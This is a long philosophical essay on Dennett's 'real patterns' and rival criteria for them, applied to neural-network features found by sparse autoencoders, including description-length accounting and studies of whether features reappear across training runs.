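James Ladyman and Don Ross make the best-known attempt to supply one in *Every Thing Must Go* (2007). They extend Dennett's idea from beliefs to everything that science describes, including electrons. They require that a real pattern be projectible, and that a model of it carry information about some data in an encoding with "logical depth less than the bit-map encoding". They also require that no physically possible device could predict the same data from another real pattern of lower logical depth.

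Logical depth is the number of steps a computer needs to produce a string from its shortest program, whereas Kolmogorov complexity is the length of that program. The first million digits of pi have a short program that takes many steps to run, so they are deep but not complex. A million random digits are complex but shallow, because their program only copies them out. Logical depth suits the chess-playing machine in the Game of Life, where describing the machine in terms of chess saves computing steps rather than description length. It is less useful for the dot frames, because printing bar code takes few steps with or without noise.

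Suñé and Martínez, in *Real patterns and indispensability*, examine Ladyman and Ross's definition term by term. For Ladyman and Ross, x projects y if one can calculate y from x, as an astronomer calculates where a planet will be from where it and its neighbours are now. They require a pattern to do this for many unobserved inputs, because otherwise a machine with the single rule "given x, print y" would count as having found a pattern. Suñé and Martínez object that many inputs can be bundled into one big input and many outputs into one big output, so a machine with one such rule would still qualify. They propose to allow only very short programs for calculating y from x. This is close to the condition that would exclude Block's machine, whose programmers bundled every conversation into one table.

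The last clause in the definition is meant to exclude patterns we could do without. It deals well with Dennett's lectern, whose supposed belief adds nothing to what we already know from its weight. The clause also gives Paul Churchland the stricter standard he needed, since Ella's beliefs would not count as real if a more efficient neuroscientific description of her let us predict everything we can predict from them.

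McAllister objects that the clause allows only one real pattern in any dataset, and that Ladyman and Ross give no reason why the world should be like that. This reading seems too strict, because the bulge at the equator doesn't allow anyone to calculate the slope at Panama and so can't make the slope redundant. He also thinks that using "physically possible" means relying on current physics to decide what exists, which breaks his rule against taking structures for granted. He is right about this, but a definition meant for science should be able to use what we have learned about the world.

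Suñé and Martínez think that the clause counts too many patterns as real. They imagine three random 200-megabyte strings, A1, A2 and A3, which join to form a 600-megabyte string, A. The dataset D is A written twice. A and A1 are both real patterns in D, since each makes D easier to describe. Suñé and Martínez then define Q as A1 followed by 200 megabytes of unrelated random digits. Q still carries all the information about D that A1 does. Q could be ruled out only by a shorter pattern from which we can calculate the whole of D, and any pattern that allows this is at least about 600 megabytes long. Q is only 400 megabytes long, so it qualifies as real.

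Their repair uses conditional complexity, K(D | P), which is the length of the shortest program that prints D when it has P as an input. A pattern Q is dispensable if there is another pattern P such that

K(D | P, Q) = K(D | P) and K(P) < K(Q).

The first part means that anyone who already has P learns nothing more from Q, and the second means that P is simpler than Q. A1 makes Q dispensable in this sense. On their definition, a pattern is real if it carries information about at least one dataset and nothing makes it dispensable for that dataset.

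This excludes the rubbish, but the formula needs one more condition. Take a frame of 900 truly random dots and let P be its first 450. P carries information about the frame, because anyone who has it needs only 450 more bits to reconstruct the whole. Nothing shorter could replace P, so it satisfies the formula, although the frame contains no pattern. Suñé and Martínez would not accept P, because they use "pattern" only for something that makes data compressible, but their formula allows it. We can exclude it by also requiring that K(P) + K(D | P) be less than the length of the bit map. A1 meets this condition because its sum is 600 megabytes and the bit map is 1,200, but P fails because its sum is 900 bits, the same as the length of the bit map.

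They acknowledge one difficulty. If we write any random string twice and call the result a dataset, the string becomes a real pattern. They reply that the data must come from actual research, but say that the question of what counts as a genuine dataset remains open. The same difficulty arises for belief, because it matters whether the data are what Ella does, how she answers questions or what happens in her brain.

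### More than one kind of evidence

Ladyman's later chapter, *Patterns All The Way Up*, moves away from the tidy case of the Game of Life. A glider shows up only in the cells, so there is no independent way to check that it is there. Scientists usually want more than one kind of evidence that something exists. Temperature, for example, affects thermometers, chemical reactions and the colour of hot iron. The mathematician Henri Poincaré did not accept atoms until Jean Perrin and others counted them by quite different methods and got matching answers. Geologists proposed moving plates to explain rocks and fossils, and accepted them after studying magnetism on the ocean floor.

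Ladyman calls this triangulation. It is a good answer to McAllister, because there is no reason to expect an arbitrary list that we subtract from one set of measurements to turn up in another. Triangulation can also strengthen the case that someone holds a belief. A man who thinks a bridge is unsafe may say so, cross it slowly and keep his children off it. These are different kinds of behaviour, but an interpreter relies on the same assumption, that he is rational, to make sense of them all. Measurements of his brain would be more independent evidence.

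Ladyman also stresses that scientific patterns lose information. According to Boyle's law, the pressure of a gas at constant temperature is inversely proportional to its volume. The law holds only approximately, and only if the volume changes slowly. The gas laws use three quantities to describe a system that has around 10^23 independent ways to vary, and nobody could work out where the molecules are from those quantities.

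### Models are not compressed copies

A compressed file is useful because we can get the original back, but we can't recover the motions of a gas's molecules from the gas laws. Tyler Millhouse makes a related complaint about Dennett in *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2021). Dennett treats high-level models as compressed versions of a system's detailed behavior because they are much simpler than low-level models. Millhouse argues that the way data scientists work complicates this picture and undermines the usual justification for real patterns.

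Suppose a program sorts 10,000 photographs, half of them of cats, into "cat" and "not cat", and gets 95% right. At best, the program compresses the list of correct answers for someone who already has the pictures, since nobody could recover a photograph from the word "cat". That list takes 10,000 bits without the program. With it, the list takes about 2,900 bits, which is enough to record which of the program's answers are wrong. But if the program is a neural network with a million adjustable numbers of 16 bits each, stating it takes 16 million bits, far more than copying out the answers. Yet if the network sorts new photographs just as well, it would be absurd to say that it had found no pattern.

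A defender of compression has two replies. There may be a far shorter description of the same pattern that nobody has found, and Dennett asked only that one exist. Or the sender and receiver could train identical networks on the answers sent so far and use them to predict the next one, so the sender doesn't have to send the million numbers. Both replies preserve a link between patterns and compression, but they also show that we cannot tell whether a particular model has found something real just by comparing its size with the size of the data. We need to know what the model predicts, from what information, and how well it does on new cases.

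Millhouse wants a more demanding test of whether a pattern is real, but he does not conclude that models are fictions. In a University of Arizona interview about a 2026 book on real patterns that he helped to edit, he says that information theory can help explain how we learn about reality from imperfect and idealised models.

### How much interpretation a pattern needs

Millhouse proposes such a test in *Really Real Patterns* (2021). He asks how hard it is to interpret a physical system as having the pattern, rather than how well a model shortens the data. If a short program can translate the system's physical states into the states of the model, the system really has the pattern. According to a summary by the Santa Fe Institute, where Millhouse was then a researcher, the more complex the interpretation has to be, the less real the pattern is likely to be. His example of a spurious pattern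 comes from researchers who scanned a dead salmon and found a signal in its brain that correlated with thinking about other people's perspectives. They wanted to warn neuroscientists how easily the steps that turn raw measurements into a map of brain activity can create a pattern.

The test also deals with an old puzzle about rocks. The temperature of a rock in the sun and the arrangement of its atoms are always changing, so we can suppose that it is never in exactly the same state twice. Given the record of a chess game of eighty moves, counting White's and Black's separately, we can draw up a table that matches the rock's state in the first second with the position after the first move, its state in the next second with the position after the second, and so on. According to this table, the rock's successive states represent a complete, legal game of chess.

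The table has to be long because it must record every move, since nobody could work out the next move by examining the rock. A chess player typically has about thirty legal moves, so recording a move takes about five bits and recording the game takes about 400. Another thousand games would need another 400,000 bits. If White had played a different move, the table would have no entry for it.

A chess computer needs interpreting too. Someone has to state which memory cells stand for which square and which pattern of voltages stands for a white knight. But there are only 64 squares, and each has only thirteen possible contents (six kinds of piece in two colours, or nothing), so the interpretation is short, and it works for every game the computer will ever play. Geometry Matters reproduces Millhouse's explanation of this difference between the computer and the rock, which is that an interpretation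 is simple when the physical states that stand for the same thing resemble each other and differ from those that stand for other things. The computer's states with a white knight on a given square have the same voltages in the same cells, whereas the rock's states with a knight on that square need have nothing in common except what the table assigns to them.

This test can separate Dennett's robots Ruth and Sally, although they act alike. Ruth's processes copy Mary's, so a fairly short key should translate Ruth's inner states into the steps of Mary's thinking, but there may be no short key for Sally.

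The test leaves open how short a key has to be. The key's length also depends on which physical quantities we list, just as the length of any program depends partly on the programming language. A more serious uncertainty is that nobody knows how long the key from brain states to beliefs would be. It could be enormous, because many quite different brain states may go with believing that the shop is shut, in different people or even in one person on different days. In that case, Dennett would still count the belief as fully real, since it predicts very well who will stay at home, but by Millhouse's test it would be less real than the computer's white knight.

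### Fluids and molecules

Wallace (2024), in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, returns to usefulness, but uses a case in which scientists understand the lower level very well. His example is a sealed box of water a few centimetres across. A physicist can describe the water as about 10^24 molecules, which takes 6 × 10^24 numbers for their positions and velocities. She can also describe it, without mentioning molecules, as a continuous fluid whose density, pressure and temperature vary smoothly from place to place. In this description, the fluid obeys the Navier–Stokes equation, the basic law of fluid motion. The molecular description does not mention a fluid, and Wallace asks whether there is really one in the box.

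Wallace thinks that identifying the fluid with all the molecules taken together, though natural, fits the physics badly. The molecules have empty space between them, while the fluid in the theory has no gaps. Physicists also do not derive the fluid's behaviour by adding up molecules as parts. In the clearest derivations he knows, they identify the fluid with certain broad waves in how the molecules are distributed.

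He also doesn't think the fluid is only a convenient fiction. Molecules consist of smaller particles, those particles are patterns in quantum fields, and physicists expect the present theory of those fields to rest on something deeper. Anyone who calls every higher level a fiction also has to call molecules and scientists fictions, and probably space and time as well.

Wallace's alternative is what he calls Dennett's Criterion, according to which "the existence of a pattern as a real thing depends on the usefulness" of theories that include it. By usefulness he mainly means explanatory power and reliable predictions. The fluid meets the criterion because nobody could calculate or explain the large-scale behaviour of the water without it. Wallace has also used the criterion to argue that the many worlds of the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics really exist, as patterns in a single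 evolving quantum system. Someone who finds that incredible can dispute either the physics or the criterion.

He thinks patterns are only part of the answer, because it is unclear what the word "real" adds. If we say some patterns are real and others are not, we have already talked about all of them as if they existed. If we mean that it is useful to treat some patterns as real, we cannot distinguish a scientist who calls them real from one who uses the same patterns without the label. And if two accounts give different conditions for being real, as Ladyman and Ross's and Millhouse's do, it is hard to see what could settle the disagreement.

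Wallace's solution comes from structural realism, the view that science describes the structure of the world rather than individual things. In his version, physicists represent the world with mathematics, and statements about objects and their properties translate that mathematics into ordinary language. There can be several good translations. For example, we can treat density as a basic property of each point in a fluid and add it up to get mass, or we can treat mass as basic and divide it by volume to define density. The mathematics is the same, and physicists have no reason to ask which translation is true.

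The reality of the fluid then depends on two things. The first is the mathematical fact that a small selection of the quantities describing the molecules evolves almost independently of the rest, and approximately as the Navier–Stokes equation requires. This fact doesn't depend on anyone's interests. The second is that talking about a fluid is the best way to put the large-scale theory into words, and this depends partly on what we find helpful. Wallace thinks that once we know both, no further question remains about whether the fluid is real.

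He applies this to belief tentatively, because theories of the mind contain far less mathematics and far more ordinary language. He is nevertheless clear that people have beliefs, and writes, "If beliefs don't really exist, then fluids don't really exist." He argues that the theory that treats people as rational agents is fairly reliable and that the best statement of it mentions beliefs, so beliefs exist at the scales and in the circumstances where the theory works. It may not work for someone who has taken LSD. Whether each belief matches some item in the brain is a further scientific question.

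The comparison holds only in part. Wallace is confident about fluids because physicists have derived much of their behaviour from that of molecules, but he says we have at most "suggestive fragments" of such a derivation for thinking. He also requires that scientists be able to understand the lower-level mechanisms that make the intentional stance work, and so far they understand very little about them. So we have a useful description of beliefs, but mostly lack the mathematical fact that should support it.

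His tolerance of rival translations does not cover Ella either. When two descriptions work equally well, as with mass and density, he uses whichever suits the task, but Brown and Jones make different predictions about what Ella will do on a given day. If anyone ever works out the mathematics of her brain, at most one of those predictions can match the result.

### The criteria side by side

All these criteria apply to patterns inside a system as well as to patterns in its behaviour. In a neural network, the obvious candidates are features, which are directions or other components of its activations that researchers treat as representing something. The table runs from the criteria that depend most on usefulness to the one that depends most on the physical system. It presents Ladyman and Ross's criterion as repaired by Suñé and Martínez.

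| Criterion | Distance from instrumentalism | What a belief needs | What an inner feature needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAllister | Small in practice: every pattern is real, so only usefulness guides the choice | Nothing further | Nothing further |
| Dennett | Moderate: the saving is objective, but we may choose between patterns | Ascribing it helps shorten the record of behaviour | Mentioning it helps shorten the record of activations |
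| Wallace | Moderate: usefulness counts, but needs support from facts about the lower level | It explains and predicts behaviour, and mechanisms in the brain account for this | It explains and predicts what the network does, and the network's computations account for this |
| Ladyman and Ross | Large: a pattern is out if a cheaper one does the same work | It predicts new behaviour, and no simpler description makes it redundant | It holds for new inputs, and no simpler description makes it redundant |
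| Millhouse | Largest: the pattern must be easy to read from the physical states | A short key translates the person's physical states into beliefs | A short key translates activations into what the feature stands for |

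## In what sense are a neural network's features compressed descriptions?

By Dennett's criterion, a feature is a real pattern if mentioning it helps shorten the record of a network's activations. But people also use "compression" to mean that training condenses a vast amount of text into a network, or that attributing beliefs to a chatbot gives a short account of what it writes. They can easily confuse evidence for one of these claims with evidence for another.

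### Text, activations and behaviour

In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) compare a language model to an MP3 file, which compresses sound by leaving out what people can't hear. A model that learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) should keep whatever in the earlier text helps with the prediction and lose the rest. For each model, they estimated how much information its activations carry about the input and how much they carry about the text that follows. Dividing the second amount by the first gives a ratio that approaches 1 when the model keeps only what helps it predict.

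They followed OLMo2 7B, an open model with seven billion adjustable numbers, through its training. At first its activations carried more and more information about the following text. Once its predictions had almost stopped improving, the activations began to lose information about the input, and the ratio moved toward 1. A version with one billion adjustable numbers went through only the first phase. Across 47 open models, the ratio correlated at 0.52 with scores on six benchmarks. The estimates are based on 10,000 samples of web text and at most four tokens at a time, so they are better for comparing models than for measuring how much information any one model retains.

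This is good evidence that training discards information that does not help with prediction, but it does not show that what remains divides into features. If you zip a file twice, the second pass hardly shortens it, because the first has already removed the regularities. Activations could also be hard to compress further, and the only way to find out is to look for a shorter description of them.

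A short description of the activations would not show that talk of beliefs works for the network, because the description might consist mostly of things that make no difference to what the network writes. And if talk of beliefs does work, we still couldn't predict the network's features from that, just as we couldn't work out which program Ruth or Sally is running.

### More features than neurons

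Researchers first looked for features in single neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how people inspecting neurons by hand in 2015 and 2016 found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by having features share neurons.

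Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give an example in which two yes-or-no features share a single number. The first feature adds 1 to the number and the second subtracts 1. A result of 1 means that only the first is present, −1 that only the second is, and 0 that neither is. The code fails only when both are present, because they cancel out and the result is again 0. If each feature is present 5% of the time, independently of the other, this happens on average once in 400 inputs.

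Sharing therefore works well for features that are rarely present, but it also depends on how a later part of the network reads the number. That part can recover the first feature by replacing negative values with zero, a simple operation that is common in neural networks. If it could only multiply the number by a constant and add another constant, it would miss at least half of the variation in each feature, however rare the features were.

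Real activations contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, so they have room for many directions that are almost at right angles and interfere with each other only slightly. Researchers have shown that small networks built to test this idea learn to use such directions to represent more features than they have neurons. The evidence from large networks is less direct. Shi and colleagues point out that a neuron can respond to two features even when there are no more features than neurons, since two features in two neurons can each lie at 45 degrees to both neurons' axes.

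### Rebuilding an activation from a few entries

If each input involves only a few of a network's features, then each activation should be roughly the sum of a few directions from a long list. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns such a list, called a dictionary. It rebuilds an activation x as

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢdᵢ.

Here b is a fixed starting point, each dᵢ is a dictionary entry (a direction of length 1), and fᵢ is a non-negative number that gives that entry's strength in this activation. The autoencoder computes each fᵢ by taking a weighted sum of the numbers in x, adding a constant and replacing any negative result with zero. The dictionary has many more entries than x has numbers, but most of the fᵢ should be zero. Researchers then examine the inputs that activate an entry and label the entry accordingly, for example as "Arabic text".

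Nobody tells the autoencoder which features to look for. In the basic version, training adjusts it to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ,

averaged over many activations, where x̂ is the rebuilt activation. The first term rewards accuracy. Without it, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, the autoencoder could invent sparse labels that did not preserve the activation. The second term rewards using few entries, and λ sets how much accuracy is worth giving up for that. The entries must have length 1 because the autoencoder could otherwise reduce the second term by making every fᵢ tiny and every dᵢ long.

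The second term rewards low strengths as well as few entries, so the autoencoder tends to underestimate the strength of active entries. Some later designs drop this term and keep only a fixed number of the strongest entries.

The basic autoencoder's loss resembles the total description length L(M) + L(D | M), but it has no term for the dictionary, so training does not penalize a longer dictionary. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) interprets a similar loss as the sum of the code lengths for the rebuilding error, the active entries and the dictionary.

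Researchers have since extended the method from activations to the steps between them. A transcoder uses a sparse dictionary to predict the output of one part of the network from its input. In circuit tracing, researchers connect the active entries of transcoders at different layers into a graph of how the network got from a prompt to its answer. The graph also includes "error nodes", which supply whatever the transcoders failed to capture, so that the graph reproduces the network's activity on that prompt exactly. These nodes serve the same purpose as the list of wrong dots in a description of Dennett's frame D.

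### Counting the bits

Some invented but realistic figures show how much a dictionary might save. If an activation consists of 768 numbers, each recorded with 8 bits, its bit map takes 6,144 bits. Suppose an autoencoder rebuilds the activation using 50 of its 24,576 dictionary entries. Identifying each entry takes 14.6 bits and recording its strength takes 8, so the description takes about 50 × (14.6 + 8) = 1,130 bits.

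The receiver also needs the dictionary, which contains 24,576 × 768 numbers and takes up about 151 million bits. Using it saves roughly 5,000 bits per activation, so the total savings exceed the dictionary's size after some 30,000 activations. Researchers normally use many millions.

So far we have left out the rebuilding error. Suppose the fifty entries account for 93% of the variance in the activations. The errors are then about a quarter as large as the original numbers, so recording each error to the same precision takes about 1.9 fewer bits than recording the original number. All 768 errors take about 4,670 bits. An exact record therefore takes 5,800 bits in total, only about 6% fewer than the bit map, and the savings make up for the size of the dictionary only after some 440,000 activations.

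Alternatively, we can accept the errors as noise, as Dennett allows with bar code. We should then compare the 1,130 bits with a bit map that has the same amount of error. If we treat the 768 numbers as independent and normally distributed, a standard formula from information theory gives a minimum of about 1.9 bits per number for an error of 7%, or 1,470 bits in all.

| Description of one activation | Error | Bits |
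|---|---|---|
| 768 numbers, recorded precisely | None beyond rounding | 6,144 |
| Fifty entries and a list of all the errors | None beyond rounding | 5,800 |
| 768 numbers, recorded coarsely | 7% of variance | 1,470 |
| Fifty entries, with the errors ignored | 7% of variance | 1,130 |

Either way, the features save about 340 bits rather than 5,000. Most of the apparent saving came from comparing an inexact description with an exact one. Leaving out the order of the fifty entries, as with Dennett's wrong dots, would save another 214 bits. The features in this example would therefore be real patterns by Dennett's standard, but more like the bar code in the noisy frame A than the one in the almost perfect frame D.

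### Choosing a dictionary by its length

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose choosing between autoencoders by description length. They imagine sending activations to a friend, who receives the active entries and the dictionary needed to interpret them. They first fix how much error is acceptable, then train autoencoders of different sizes that meet this standard. They round the strengths of the active entries as coarsely as the standard allows and pick the autoencoder whose active entries take the fewest bits to send.

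The researchers tried this on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. Autoencoders with very large dictionaries used few entries at a time, but many of these entries looked like whole digits, as if the autoencoder had memorised examples. Autoencoders with small dictionaries used many entries at a time, and these looked like dots or fragments. The shortest description came from a dictionary of intermediate size, whose entries looked like pen strokes that could belong to several digits. This is encouraging because the researchers hadn't built into the method the fact that people write digits in strokes. But the images are simple, and the researchers judged by eye that strokes were the better units.

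Sparsity alone would not have picked that dictionary. Suppose two properties, A and B, are each present in 10% of activations, independently of each other. A dictionary can have one entry for each, or three entries for "A only", "B only" and "both". The three-entry version is sparser, with an average of 0.19 active entries instead of 0.20. By the entropy formula, however, it takes 0.95 bits per activation, compared with 0.94 for the two-entry version. If A and B usually occur together, say in 8% of activations, the three-entry version takes only 0.69 bits, while the two-entry version still takes 0.94. Description length therefore favours splitting a feature only in some cases, while sparsity always favours it.

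The method does not always find the natural units, though. Lewis Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, imagines a network that represents coloured shapes by combining one of three colours with one of three shapes. A dictionary of six entries would capture this, but a large enough autoencoder might learn nine, one for each combination. If all nine combinations are equally common and we encode each entry separately, as Ayonrinde and colleagues do, the six entries take 5.5 bits per activation and the nine take 4.5, so the method selects the nine. A code that uses the fact that every object has exactly one colour and one shape needs 3.2 bits with either dictionary, so the method then selects the six because their dictionary is shorter. The result therefore depends on the code as well as on the activations.

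Ayonrinde and colleagues also estimated the savings for GPT-2, an early language model. A published autoencoder for its eighth layer used 65 of its 25,000 entries at a time and accounted for 93% of the variance. At 7 bits per strength, this description takes 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 for sending all 768 numbers directly. They call the comparison slightly unfair because only the autoencoder makes errors, but I think it is very unfair, since by the estimate above, sending the numbers with the same amount of error would take only about 1,470 bits.

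They also considered a dictionary with a separate entry for every possible text of 128 tokens. They calculate that it needs 13,993 bits per token, but they multiplied the 7 bits for the strength by the 1,999 bits that identify the entry. Their own formula adds the two, which gives about 2,006 bits.

This extreme case suggests a much shorter description than any in the paper. The 1,999 bits encode the 128 tokens. Anyone who has GPT-2 can run it on that text and recompute all 128 activations exactly, so each activation takes less than 16 bits to describe. GPT-2 has about 124 million adjustable numbers, which take some four billion bits to store, but even with those bits included, this description becomes shorter than the autoencoder's after about three million tokens. The best compression of a network's activations is therefore the network and its input, and this description does not mention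 features.

Features save some work, as gliders do in the Game of Life. Adding up 65 entries takes about 50,000 multiplications, while running the first eight layers of GPT-2 takes more than 50 million per token. But a computer does either in a moment, so the main benefit is to people, who can read a list of labelled entries but learn little from the multiplications.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, accept that compression is not enough for this purpose, since a zip file need not be any easier to understand than the original. The 2024 paper therefore adds a condition called independent additivity. People must be able to understand each feature separately, and to understand several together by adding up what they know about each. This condition excludes many efficient codes, but it concerns what people can use and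 does not make a pattern any more real in Dennett's sense.

### Features with more than one dimension

*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea by using description length to study the shape of features. An ordinary dictionary entry is a single direction, so it can only be more or less active. The paper's autoencoders group directions into blocks, and an active block can point anywhere within the few dimensions it covers. A block for curves, for example, could indicate both that a picture contains a curve and which way the curve faces.

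Their bit count includes the reconstruction error and a share of the dictionary, as well as the active blocks and their contents. To decide how much error to accept, they made the activations of DINOv3, an image model, less and less precise and checked how well simple programs could still use them. Image classification hardly suffered until the error reached about 20% of the variance, but estimating distances required an error below about 10%. What counted as noise therefore depended on the task, but they could measure it once they had chosen one.

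At 20% error, blocks described DINOv3's activations in fewer bits than single directions did, for every dictionary size tested. Blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions. Blocks that could use sixteen dimensions used only about three on average. Much of the saving comes from having fewer things to identify. Picking out sixty active directions from 24,576 takes about 600 bits, while picking out twenty active blocks of three dimensions from 8,192 takes about 200.

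The results also change the interpretation of the curve detectors in InceptionV1, an older image model. Each of these neurons responds to curves facing a certain way. Sparse autoencoders later found more such features, each covering a narrow range of angles, but Fel and colleagues found a single block that covers every angle. By the standard of description length, the individual curve detectors look less like separate features and more like positions on one feature, as north-east is a position on a compass. Fel and colleagues tested image models, so it is still unclear whether blocks of this size also suit language models.

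### A summary, a pattern or an atom

Researchers do not agree on what a feature is. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds that they use the word for neurons, directions, dictionary entries and parts of circuits. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) add in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that "feature" sometimes means something inside the network (a vehicle, in philosophers' terms) and sometimes the property of the input that it stands for (its content), such as being in Arabic. Even if we use the word only for vehicles, the claim that a network has an Arabic feature can have a weak, moderate or strong meaning.

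On the weakest reading, instrumentalism about features, a feature is a convenient summary. A researcher can learn something useful about an activation from the fact that the Arabic entry is active, without asking whether that entry corresponds to anything in the network. This view is hard to refute, but it gives no reason to expect the same entry to be useful for any other purpose.

On a stronger reading, a feature is a real pattern in the activations. The Arabic entry then has to save more bits than it takes to store. In the illustration above, storing one entry takes 6,144 bits and the average saving is about 7 bits each time an entry is active, so a typical entry has to be active about 900 times to make up for its storage. If it is active in one activation out of 10,000, those 900 uses require about nine million activations. A rare feature may therefore count as real in a large body of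 data but not in a small one, just as Brown's complicated rule is worth stating only if the series of dots is long enough.

But an entry can improve the description of a network's activations without mattering to what the network does. The basic autoencoder is trained to reduce squared error, so it concentrates on whatever varies most in the activations. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Braun and colleagues in which an autoencoder used 593 entries for a cluster around one highly variable direction. Scrambling that direction, except at the first token, barely changed the model's output. When Braun and colleagues trained another autoencoder to preserve the output as well as later activations, it used only two entries for the cluster.

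On the strongest reading, features are the basic units from which the network builds its whole computation. For example, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, call the feature the fundamental unit of a network's representations. If this is right, a complete list of features and their connections would fully account for what the network does.

Lewis Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind when he wrote his critique, thinks this goes well beyond the evidence. He accepts that networks represent many features as directions, but doubts that they represent everything this way or that each direction has a meaning people can understand in isolation. For instance, a program that repeats a step ten times may keep a counter. The counter is essential to the program but does not stand for anything in the input or output, so examining the inputs for which it is active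 would not reveal what it does.

He also draws on Dennett's distinction between explicit and tacit representation. Fodor already accepted that a program need not contain symbols for its rules, and the same may be true of its reasons. The chess program AlphaZero, for example, may prefer one move to another because it has searched a huge number of continuations. The preference shows up in its choice, but the reasons for it may not be written down anywhere in the program. In these cases features are at most a by-product of the computation. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) makes the related claim that grammar is a real pattern in people and in language models even if neither contains a circuit devoted to it.

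These examples show that a network could work without a feature for everything it does, but they don't show that language models work this way. AlphaZero's search is a separate procedure that its programmers wrote, and Lewis Smith would be surprised to find a literal tree search inside a language model. Experiments on language models give more direct evidence. Shi and colleagues report that Marks and colleagues traced how a small model makes verbs agree with their subjects, using dictionary entries together with error nodes. The model broke down when they removed some of the error nodes, so it depended partly on what the dictionary had left out as noise. A defender of atoms can reply that a better dictionary, perhaps one made of blocks, would have captured this part, but nobody has shown that yet.

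A view between real patterns and atoms is also possible. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that explanations in this field should be "ontic", meaning that they refer to things that really exist and do not merely help us predict. They compare features to subatomic particles, which physicists also had to posit before they could explain what they saw. An explanation is faithful, in their sense, to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer, so getting the right output is not enough. A feature therefore has to do more than shorten the record, because it has to fit into an account of how one activation leads to the next. But it does not have to be a single direction or have a simple meaning.

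Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that there is one ideal explanation of this kind for each network. Williams and colleagues see no reason to assume so. Biologists study organisms, organs, cells and molecules without asking which is the real mechanism, and researchers may likewise need different ways of dividing up a network to control it, predict it or detect deception. However, an organ consists of cells, so descriptions of the two can both be true. Two dictionaries of the same size for the same layer may not be related in this way. If they contain different entries and describe the activations equally well, they are more like Brown's and Jones's interpretations of Ella, and we cannot tell from the comparison with biology whether both can be right. Researchers can at least find out how often this happens by training the same autoencoder twice from different random starting points.

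## Are features found in the model or put there by the method?

An autoencoder's dictionary starts as a set of random directions, which training turns into features. If those features are in the model, two autoencoders that differ only in their random starting points should learn much the same dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two autoencoders with 32,768 entries each on activations from the sixth layer of Pythia 160M, a language model with 160 million parameters, using the same eight billion tokens in the same order. Only 42% of the features in one dictionary had a counterpart in the other. The figure was 30% for dictionaries of about 131,000 entries trained on Llama 3 8B, a much larger model.

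### Features that come back

The entries come out in a different order each time, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs them to make the pairs as similar as possible on average. They counted a feature as shared if it and its partner had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. This measure is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, so 0.7 allows an angle of about 45 degrees. A match this close is very unlikely to be an accident, because an activation in Pythia 160M has 768 numbers, and two random directions in 768 dimensions are almost always within seven degrees of a right angle.

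Training more autoencoders reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine of them, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these were easy to understand. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in another dictionary responded to small groups of letters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an autoencoder is a useful way to divide up activations, but that we should not treat its dictionary as a list of the features a model truly uses.

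Later studies found that some features reappear more reliably. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the seventh layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 entries of which 64 were active at a time. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. This test was easier to pass than Paulo and Belrose's because it compared only the directions that rebuild an activation, not the ones that detect the feature.

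Stability also depends on the autoencoder's design. With the basic design, about 80% of features were stable and fewer than 1% were unstable, but it explained only 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for the design that keeps a fixed number of entries. Longer training reduced the unstable share, which levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens.

The newest results, from November 2026, show that with the wrong settings, very few features reappear across runs. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared three runs at each of three settings on Pythia 70M. About 64% of features reappeared in both other runs when 64 entries were active at a time, 56% when 128 were, and only 3% when 256 were. An activation in this model has 512 numbers, so the last setting allows one active entry for every two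 numbers. With so little sparsity, there are probably too many equally good dictionaries to choose from.

Lim and colleagues could also predict from a single run which features would reappear. Given one stable and one unstable feature, their formula ranked the stable one higher about 87% of the time. The best predictor was how close a feature's direction was to others in the same dictionary. Features in crowded regions reappeared more often than isolated ones, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. To check that these were not just chance matches with a neighbour, they compared when the features were active. Matched features were active on the same tokens, with a typical correlation of 0.90, while the correlation with the second-best match was at most 0.03.

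In all three studies, the autoencoders were trained on the same data in the same order, which probably made their features easier to match. The figures may therefore be somewhat lower for fully independent runs.

### What happens to the rest

Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much the unstable features mattered by removing some features from the rebuilt activations and feeding the result back into GPT-2. They removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, because unstable features are active less often. Even so, removing the stable features damaged GPT-2's predictions much more. The unstable features also tended to track the spelling of words. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatically written descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features.

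However, the unstable features were not simply noise, because although the individual directions changed from run to run, as a group they stayed in much the same limited region of the activation space. Similarly, we can describe any position on a map by its distance north and east of a starting point, or use different axes, north-east and south-east, to cover the same map.

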